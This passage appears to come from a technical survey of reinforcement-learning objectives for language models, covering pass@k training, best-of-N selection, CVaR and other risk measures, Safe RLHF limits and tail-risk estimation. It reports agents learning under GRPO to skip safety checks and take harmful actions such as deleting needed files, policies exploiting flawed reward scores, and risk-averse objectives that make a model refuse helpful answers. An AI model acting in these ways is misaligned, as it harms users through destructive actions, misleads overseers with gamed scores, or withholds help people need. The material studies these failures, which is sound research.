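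Sun and colleagues object to any curve that depends only on a prompt's own success rate. Early in training, most success rates are close to zero, so such a curve gives almost the same weight to a prompt the model is about to learn and to one it is far from learning. Their method, CurveRL, uses each prompt's rank among the others. Let $F(p)$ be the share of recent prompts with a success rate of at most $p$, and let $f$ be its density. The goal is the average of $\log F(p(x))$, which gives each prompt the weight $f(p)/F(p)$. This favors low-ranking prompts whose success rates are common. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, $F(p)$ would equal $p$ and the goal would be the same as MaxRL's.

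CurveRL estimates $F$ from the previous ten training steps and keeps updating it, so the method has no fixed goal for comparing two finished models. If $F$ were always the current distribution, the average of $\log F$ would be the same however good the model was, because $F$ only ranks prompts against each other.

The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, averaged over five sets of math problems, in percent.

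| Training | pass@1 | pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.5 | 33.8 |
| GRPO | 16.1 | 32.6 |
| MaxRL | 16.9 | 37.7 |
| CurveRL | 17.1 | 39.9 |

Training with GRPO slightly lowered pass@64, while training with MaxRL or CurveRL raised it without lowering pass@1. CurveRL's lead over MaxRL on pass@1 is tiny, and MaxRL did better on two of the five sets. CurveRL's lead on pass@64 is more convincing because it appears on all five sets and also with a 4-billion-parameter model, where the relative lead was 9.7%.

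### Picking the winner

Pass@k counts a prompt as solved if any of k attempts is right, but this helps a user only if there is a way to tell which attempt is right. A proof checker can do this reliably, and a good set of tests can do it nearly as well, but for medical or legal questions often nobody can. Barakat and colleagues add that several attempts are impractical for many products, and that even products that can make several may need a reliable single answer when the checker fails.

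On the look-alike prompts, the 60–40 policy's two attempts are both right 28% of the time. They differ 48% of the time, and one of them is then always right. If the selector picks the right one with probability $s$, the overall success rate is $0.28+0.48s$, which is 0.76 for a perfect selector and 0.52 for a coin toss. Always answering A succeeds 60% of the time without a selector, so training for pass@2 does better only if the selector picks correctly in more than two thirds of the cases where the attempts differ.

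When a reward model's score decides which attempt is kept, more attempts can make the result worse. Suppose 89% of a model's answers are mediocre, with a true value of 0.5, and 10% are good, with a value of 1. The reward model scores both kinds correctly, but it gives its highest score to the remaining 1%, which are worthless. As the number of attempts grows, the average score of the chosen answer keeps rising. Its average true value rises from 0.55 with one attempt to 0.77 with 16, but falls to 0.37 with 100, because the attempts then usually include a worthless answer, which is chosen.

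In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) found that best-of-$N$ is very good at raising whatever score it uses. They calculated the highest expected reward that any policy can reach at a given KL divergence from the original model. On a summarization task and a safety task, best-of-$N$ came close to this limit at every divergence they tested, while PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimization fell well short. At the largest divergences, getting close to the limit took almost 10,000 attempts per prompt.

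They also derive how much true reward the best policy under a KL penalty loses by optimizing a flawed score. The result doesn't cover best-of-$N$ itself, but a large $N$ has much the same effect as a weak penalty. If the score overrates an answer by 0.5, the answer's weight in the policy grows by an extra factor of $e^{0.5/\beta}$ before rescaling. This factor is 2.7 for $\beta=0.5$ and 148 for $\beta=0.1$.

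Training for best-of-$N$ with a flawed score probably makes the problem worse, because it gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers, whose scores are most likely to be too high. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging the scores of $n$ reward models shrinks the loss in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ if the models' errors are independent. But developers often build reward models from the same base model, and averaging does not remove the errors the models share.

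## Tail risk and limits on rare harm

Some safety goals depend on a policy's worst outcomes, rather than on its best answers as best-of-$N$ goals do. Suppose an agent can free up disk space in two ways. Deleting old files immediately earns a reward of 1 in 99% of cases, but in the other 1% it destroys something the user needs and earns −50. Checking the files first always earns 0.4. Deleting immediately has the higher expected reward, at 0.49. But its worst 5% of outcomes average −9.2, compared with 0.4 for checking first, because a fifth of them earn −50.

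Four measures of risk come up often in this field:

- A concave utility $U(r)$ rises more and more slowly as the reward $r$ grows, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. The policy's score is the average of $U(r)$.
- Exponential risk uses the utility $-e^{-kr}$, with $k>0$, and converts the average back into units of reward: $-\frac1k\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-kr}]$. This is the certain reward that would be exactly as good as the gamble.
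- The $\alpha$-quantile, or value at risk, is the reward that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes from the rest.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over that worst fraction.

| Measure | Delete at once | Check first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.49 | 0.4 |
| Exponential risk, $k=0.1$ | −8.67 | 0.4 |
| 5% quantile | 1 | 0.4 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −9.2 | 0.4 |

Deleting at once scores better on the quantile, and it would still do so if the disaster meant a loss of 5,000 instead of 50. The quantile depends on where the worst 5% of outcomes ends and does not depend on how bad the outcomes within it are.

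### When a new reward is enough

For a single answer, a concave utility of the reward is another reward. A program can compute $U(r)$ for each outcome and use it as a fixed score, so expected utility passes the mixing test. Exponential risk on any one prompt also passes, because taking the logarithm doesn't change the order of policies.

Often a developer can change the disaster's score instead of using a special function. If the disaster scores −60 instead of −50, deleting at once averages 0.39, and checking first has the higher average. Whether to make such a change depends on what the −50 means. If it already measures how bad the disaster is compared with a success, the average is arguably the right guide, and risk aversion counts the same harm twice. If it is only a number that a reward model produced, there is less reason to trust the average.

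If each answer's reward is certain, a utility that rises with the reward can't change which answer is best. It can change the choice only when the same action can turn out well or badly, as it can for the agent with the disk.

Tasks with many steps are harder because the best choice can depend on how much reward has already been earned. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total reward, and it must choose between a certain 4 and a coin toss for 10 or nothing. If it has earned nothing so far, the certain 4 is better, with a utility of 2 against an average of 1.58 for the toss. If it has already earned 100, the toss is slightly better, with an average utility of 10.24 against 10.20. A Markovian reward can't take past earnings into account because it depends only on the present state and action.

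Skalse and Abate formalize this in their Theorem 2. If two Markovian rewards rank all possible sequences of states and actions in the same order by total reward, then one total is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So, except in trivial cases, no Markovian reward has a total equal to a concave utility of the original total. This rules out the exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities that economists commonly use.

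Under exponential utility, past rewards multiply the utility of every possible future by the same factor, so they don't affect the agent's choice. But with discounting, later rewards count for less, so the agent's effective risk aversion fades with time, and a Markovian reward can't reproduce that either.

The theorem assumes a discount of at least 0.5 per step, which nearly all applications satisfy. Skalse and Abate don't know whether their result needs this assumption. The theorem also assumes that the two rewards agree on every sequence, including those that can't happen in the given environment. If each state can be reached by only one path, and no more reward is earned after a path ends, a Markovian reward can reproduce any utility, because the state determines the whole history. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight, since the designer would need to know the environment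 in detail and the reward wouldn't carry over to another one.

The exception matters more for language models because the text so far records every earlier step, so a program that scores the finished text can apply $U$ to the final score. In other tasks, a designer can add the accumulated reward to the state, along with the step number if there is a discount. The reward for each step is then the amount by which that step raises $U(\text{total})$. This makes the reward Markovian again, but it creates many more states to learn about.

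### Why CVaR is different

As we saw with the worst 5% of answers, CVaR fails the mixing test even for a single answer, so no fixed reward ranks policies the same way. For example, with $\alpha=0.5$, a policy that always earns 0 ties with one that earns −1 a quarter of the time and +1 otherwise. Both have a CVaR of 0, but an even mixture of the two has a CVaR of −0.25.

R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev found a formula that makes CVaR much easier to optimize. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, write it for rewards as

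$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)=\max_\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\eta-\frac1\alpha\,(\eta-r)_+\Big],$$

where $(\eta-r)_+$ is the amount by which the reward falls short of a threshold $\eta$, or zero if it doesn't. Raising $\eta$ slightly changes the average at the rate of 1 minus $1/\alpha$ times the share of outcomes below $\eta$. The average therefore rises until a fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes lies below the threshold, then falls. The best threshold is the $\alpha$-quantile, and there the expression equals the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$.

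For a fixed $\eta$, the expression in brackets is an ordinary reward, and its average is linear in the policy. CVaR is the highest of these linear functions, which is why it is convex and, unlike diversity, never requires a policy to randomize over answers. For the agent with the disk, the best policy always checks first. (Over many steps, the best policy may need a memory of the past, but it still doesn't need to toss coins.)

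The formula also gives a fixed reward with the right optimum. Let $C^*$ be the highest CVaR that any policy reaches, and let $\eta^*$ be the threshold for a policy that reaches it. Use the truncated reward

$$\tilde r=\eta^*-\frac1\alpha\,(\eta^*-r)_+.$$

Every policy's average truncated reward is at most its CVaR, because CVaR is the maximum of this average over all thresholds. No policy's CVaR exceeds $C^*$, and the best policy's average truncated reward is exactly $C^*$. Any other policy that maximizes the average truncated reward must also reach $C^*$, so its CVaR is $C^*$ too.

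This reward still ranks other policies wrongly. In the example with $\alpha=0.5$, suppose the model could also always earn +1. That policy would be best, and the right threshold would be 1. Outcomes of −1, 0 and +1 would then get truncated rewards of −3, −1 and 1. The policy that always earns 0 would have an average truncated reward of −1, and the gamble would have an average of 0, although their CVaRs are equal.

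### Searching for the threshold

The right threshold depends on the best policy, which nobody knows before training. A natural algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Sample outcomes from the current policy and set $\eta$ to their $\alpha$-quantile.
2. Train the policy on the truncated reward with $\eta$ fixed.
3. Repeat until neither changes.

With exact steps, CVaR never falls, because the new policy's average truncated reward is at least the old policy's CVaR, and the new CVaR is at least that average. But the algorithm can stop at a policy that isn't the best one. If the agent starts by always deleting at once, the 5% quantile is 1, so a disaster gets a truncated reward of −1,019 and checking first gets −11. Deleting at once still averages −9.2, so the agent never changes. If it had already been checking first in 5% of cases, the quantile would be 0.4 and the next round would switch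 to checking first, which is the better policy.

A threshold can also be too low. Suppose the agent always checks first, and a third method always earns 1. With a threshold of 0.4, the truncated reward gives no credit above 0.4, so the agent has no reason to switch to the third method.

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) avoids this problem by introducing risk aversion slowly. Its program samples answers to a batch of prompts and at first trains on all of them, so that the model learns from good answers too. It then gradually reduces the share it trains on, keeping the lowest-scoring answers.

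This method was tested on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which had to continue movie reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. The table gives average scores (higher is better) on the prompts with the worst starting scores.

| Task | Ordinary preference training | Risk-averse training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Movie reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 | 2.83 |

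The gains on the two toxicity tasks are much larger than the variation between runs. On movie reviews, the standard deviations over three runs are 0.37 and 0.51, so that gain is less certain. Fluency fell slightly, with perplexity on positive reviews rising from 44.3 to 47.4 (lower is better).

These results mostly concern hard prompts, not rare failures on ordinary ones. The program ranks the whole batch together, so the lowest scores may come almost entirely from prompts that begin with an insult. Liu and colleagues instead compute the CVaR of the answers' scores for each prompt, then average it over prompts. They also train one model for many risk levels by giving it $\alpha$ as an extra input, so users can choose how cautious it is.

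A second network predicts the threshold for each prompt and risk level. With $\alpha=0.05$, each answer that scores above the threshold raises it by one unit and each answer that scores below lowers it by 19, so it settles where 5% of answers score below it. The threshold and the policy are updated together in small steps. Liu and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a stationary point, which need not be the best policy.

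A model with 70 million parameters was trained on five risk levels and tested on four others. The table gives CVaR on a safety benchmark, where higher values mean less harm. The standard deviations are about 0.2, except for the untrained model.

| Model | Worst 20% of answers | Worst 80% of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Earlier method, trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
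| Earlier method, trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Earlier method, a separate model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matches the separate models with only 1% more parameters. But the model trained on the worst 10% does almost as well at both levels, so on this benchmark, a user has little reason to choose anything but the most cautious setting. A test that also measured helpfulness would better show how useful an adjustable model is.

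### Cautious sampling from image models

A developer can also apply CVaR without training. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, leave an image generator unchanged and steer its sampling toward low cost, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original distribution. At a fixed threshold, the truncated cost is an ordinary cost, so existing steering methods work, and the developer only has to add a search over the threshold, which is a single number.

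That search can have several local optima, as in the disk example, where thresholds of 0.4 and 1 each suit a different policy. Liang and Yu add a quadratic penalty that, if strong enough, leaves only one local optimum. The program can then repeatedly compare two thresholds and discard a third of the remaining range. The penalty shifts the answer slightly, though less if it is weaker.

The experiments compare the proposed sampler with one that optimizes average cost. The first task uses artificial data with many extreme values. In the second, Stable Diffusion generates images of cats and receives a higher reward for those that compress well.

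| Task and measure | Original model | Average cost or reward | CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial data, mean cost | 2.37 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Artificial data, mean of worst 20% | 8.38 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| Cat images, mean reward | −96.0 | −73.0 | −67.1 |
| Cat images, mean of worst 20% | −123.4 | −89.7 | −78.4 |

The CVaR sampler improved the mean as well as the tail, although it does not target the mean. One likely reason is that, in the artificial test, the truncated cost multiplies everything above the threshold by five while the KL penalty stays the same. This makes the sampler optimize harder, so some of the gain may be unrelated to risk. Liang and Yu report a better trade-off between tail performance and likelihood under the original model on the artificial data. When they rewarded attractive images instead, the gains were very small.

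### Why GRPO can learn to take risks

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, built SafeTask, a set of 1,295 harmless requests for agents that use tools. About 12% of episodes contain a hidden hazard. An agent can act directly or check first, but checking slightly reduces its reward. After GRPO training, agents checked less and caused more harm than before. Multiplying the negative rewards by four or eight did not solve the problem.

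Some researchers blame the average reward when agents risk rare disasters, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation may matter more. Suppose an agent checks first in 8 of a group's 16 episodes and earns 0.4 in each. In the other 8 it acts directly and earns 1, except for a 10% chance each time of earning −50. Acting directly averages −4.1, so expected reward strongly favors checking. But in a group without a disaster, GRPO gives each careful episode an advantage of −1. In a group with one disaster, each careful episode gets only +0.24, because the disaster greatly increases the standard deviation. Over all groups, the advantage of careful episodes averages −0.27, so the agent learns to stop checking.

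Dong and colleagues give the same explanation for why larger penalties fail. A larger penalty also increases the standard deviation, which cancels the penalty's effect.

Their method, tail-aware post-training (TAP), standardizes the rewards in each group and then applies exponential risk. An episode with standardized reward $z_i$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-2z_i}$, and its push is 1 minus the product of the group size and its weight. In the example, careful episodes now get a push of −0.96 in groups without a disaster and +0.996 in groups with one. Their average push is +0.15, so the agent learns to check.

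Without the standardization, exponential risk would amount to a fixed reward for whole episodes. Dong and colleagues add it because risk aversion would otherwise fade as the rewards in a group become more alike. But it also causes TAP to penalize some careful behavior. If the agent acts directly without harm in 15 episodes and checks first in one, TAP penalizes the careful episode as severely as it would penalize a single disastrous one.

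The table shows harm as a percentage of episodes with a hazard, and completion as a percentage of episodes without one. CAPE-Bench is a second benchmark with hidden facts that determine whether an action is allowed.

| Model and method | SafeTask, harm | SafeTask, completion | CAPE-Bench, harm | CAPE-Bench, completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 91.6 | 96.7 | 31.2 | 64.8 |
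| Qwen3-8B, prompt asking for caution | 85.5 | 96.2 | 35.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 99.7 | 99.7 | 86.3 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO with adjustable penalty | 99.1 | 99.4 | 91.4 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, TAP | 66.5 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 94.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B, untrained | 84.8 | 88.2 | 34.4 | 66.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B, prompt asking for caution | 80.0 | 86.9 | 37.6 | 71.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B, GRPO | 99.3 | 98.9 | 86.1 | 84.6 |
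| OLMo-3-7B, GRPO with adjustable penalty | 97.2 | 97.8 | 71.5 | 83.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B, TAP | 81.6 | 94.1 | 27.9 | 74.6 |

TAP is clearly safer than GRPO in every comparison, and Qwen's result on CAPE-Bench is excellent. But on SafeTask, agents trained with TAP still cause harm in most hazardous episodes, and a cautious prompt works slightly better than TAP for OLMo.

### Limits on how often something may happen

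Some safety goals are to maximize reward within a limit, such as "at most 1% of answers may break this rule". Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward can rank policies the same way as such a goal, unless the limit makes no difference or the reward and the limited quantity rank policies alike.

The standard method is Safe RLHF, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) summarizes. It fits one model to human judgments of helpfulness and another to judgments of harm, and then solves

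$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le d,$$

where $c$ is the harm cost. If $c$ is 1 for an answer that breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, $d=0.01$ means a limit of 1%. The policy trains on the reward $r-\lambda c$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it is below.

The best policy may have to randomize. Suppose a rule-breaking answer gets a reward of 1 and a permitted one gets 0.4. With a limit of 1%, the best policy breaks the rule exactly 1% of the time and averages 0.406. Training leads to a policy that always breaks the rule if the multiplier $\lambda$ is below 0.6, and one that never does if $\lambda$ is above 0.6. At exactly 0.6, all policies tie. The multiplier and the policy can therefore swing back and forth. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*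 (2026) reduces these swings with "optimistic" updates, which anticipate the next change.

A KL penalty also helps, because it makes the best policy unique and lets it change smoothly with $\lambda$. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and $\beta=0.1$, then with a fixed $\lambda$ of about 1.06 the best policy breaks the rule exactly 1% of the time.

The example also shows that optimization will push rule-breaking up to the limit if breaking the rule raises reward. If the limit covers all prompts together, the model may concentrate its violations on the few prompts where they raise reward most. A developer who wants as little rule-breaking as possible needs to penalize it even when it is below the limit.

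Mohri and colleagues describe such limits as a projection in their paper on the alignment game. Among the distributions of final answers that meet the limit, the target is the one closest in KL divergence to the policy's current distribution. If 10% of answers break the rule and the limit is 1%, the target multiplies the probability of each rule-breaking answer by 0.1 and that of every other answer by 1.1. The policy then moves toward this target. For limits on averages, the target has the form $q(z)\propto\nu_\pi(z)\,e^{-\lambda c(z)}$, which again gives a reward of $-\lambda c$, with $\lambda$ as the multiplier.

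They call the resulting algorithm Safety-GRPO but don't test it. As written, it has a flaw when there is a single yes-or-no rule. The only possible rewards are 0 and $-\lambda$, and GRPO's standardization removes $\lambda$, so the push against rule-breaking is the same whether $\lambda$ is 0.01 or 10. This may also explain why the adjustable penalty did so badly in the tests by Dong and colleagues.

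### Average limits and rare failures

When harm comes in degrees, a limit on the average doesn't limit how often serious harm occurs. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves this with a simple construction. If 9% of cases have a harm score of 1.1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.099, which meets a limit of 0.1 even though 9% of cases score above 1.

One method limits the damage when fine-tuning on new data may weaken a model's safety training. For each example in a safety dataset, it measures how much the log-probability of the safe answer has fallen, and it allows a fall of more than 0.1 on at most 5% of examples. The count of these examples has no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with a larger, sloping function. Training follows the ordinary fine-tuning gradient unless that would risk breaking the 5% limit, in which case the method makes the smallest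 correction that keeps the model within the limit.

At the settings in their main experiments, the sloping function equals ten times the fall in log-probability, or zero if the log-probability has risen. The method therefore limits the average fall to 0.005, and improvements on some examples can't offset losses on others. This is stricter than the 5% limit requires. They report better results than earlier defenses on three models. In the main tests, half of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful examples.

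*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares whole cost distributions instead. Its condition, first-order stochastic dominance, requires the new model to be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm. This controls the tail without a choice of $\alpha$, but it guarantees only that the new model is at least as safe as the reference model.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) combines CVaR with multipliers for multi-step tasks. It applies CVaR to single-step rewards, weighted by how often the policy visits each state, rather than to the total reward for a run. The truncated reward is then Markovian, so any standard algorithm can train the policy while the program adjusts the thresholds and multipliers. But a policy with one collision per hundred steps in every run gets the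 same score as one that collides at every step in 1% of runs.

They tested the method on simulated robots that had to navigate safely. The table compares it with PPO trained without any limit.

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, CVaR limit | Reward, PPO | Reward, CVaR limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
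| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The method eliminated violations in the final ten episodes of each task, but it reduced reward on Button by almost 90%. PPO had no limit, so these results don't show whether CVaR is better than an ordinary limit on average cost.

### Finding and scoring rare harms

All of these methods learn from samples, and rare harms seldom appear in samples, which makes testing difficult too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes limits that hold with a stated probability. An evaluator needs about 300 samples without a violation to be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 1%, and about three million to be equally confident that it is below one in a million.

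One remedy is to look for harm deliberately. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a second sampler to find low-reward answers, so that the model gets more training in avoiding them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similar idea for measurement. The method alters a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, samples from that version, and weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in a hundred under the unsafe version, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000. Ten thousand samples from the unsafe version would contain about a hundred occurrences, while the same number from the original would probably contain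 none. Neither method helps with a kind of harm that its sampler never produces.

For tool use, a developer can create the hazards deliberately. Dong and colleagues made hazards appear in 40% of training episodes and reweighted the results to match how often they really occur. This method works only for hazards that someone has thought of.

Unreliable scores are a harder problem, because CVaR depends entirely on the lowest scores and reward models are trained on few examples of extreme harm. Suppose one answer in a thousand is harmful, and the reward model gives terrible scores to that answer and to 1% of harmless ones. About ten of every eleven answers with terrible scores are then harmless, so training mostly teaches the model to avoid harmless answers. With $\alpha=0.05$, the truncated reward also multiplies any error below the threshold by 20. A harmful answer that gets a high score never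 enters the tail.

### The cost of caution

Refusing is often the least risky answer. Suppose a helpful answer earns 1 in 98% of cases and −5 in the rest, and a refusal always earns 0. The helpful answer averages 0.88, but its worst 5% of cases average −1.4, so maximizing CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ means always refusing. At $\alpha=0.2$, the helpful answer's CVaR is 0.4, which is better than refusing. The two answers tie at $\alpha=0.12$, and the mathematics doesn't determine whether $\alpha$ should be above or below that value. Liu and colleagues note that even outside AI, there is no generally accepted way to choose $\alpha$. People usually follow a regulation or try several values.

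Scoring a refusal as 0 also assumes that refusing harms nobody. Someone who asks what to do about a suspected poisoning may be much worse off without an answer. If the refusal scores −2 in that case, the helpful answer ranks higher even at $\alpha=0.05$.
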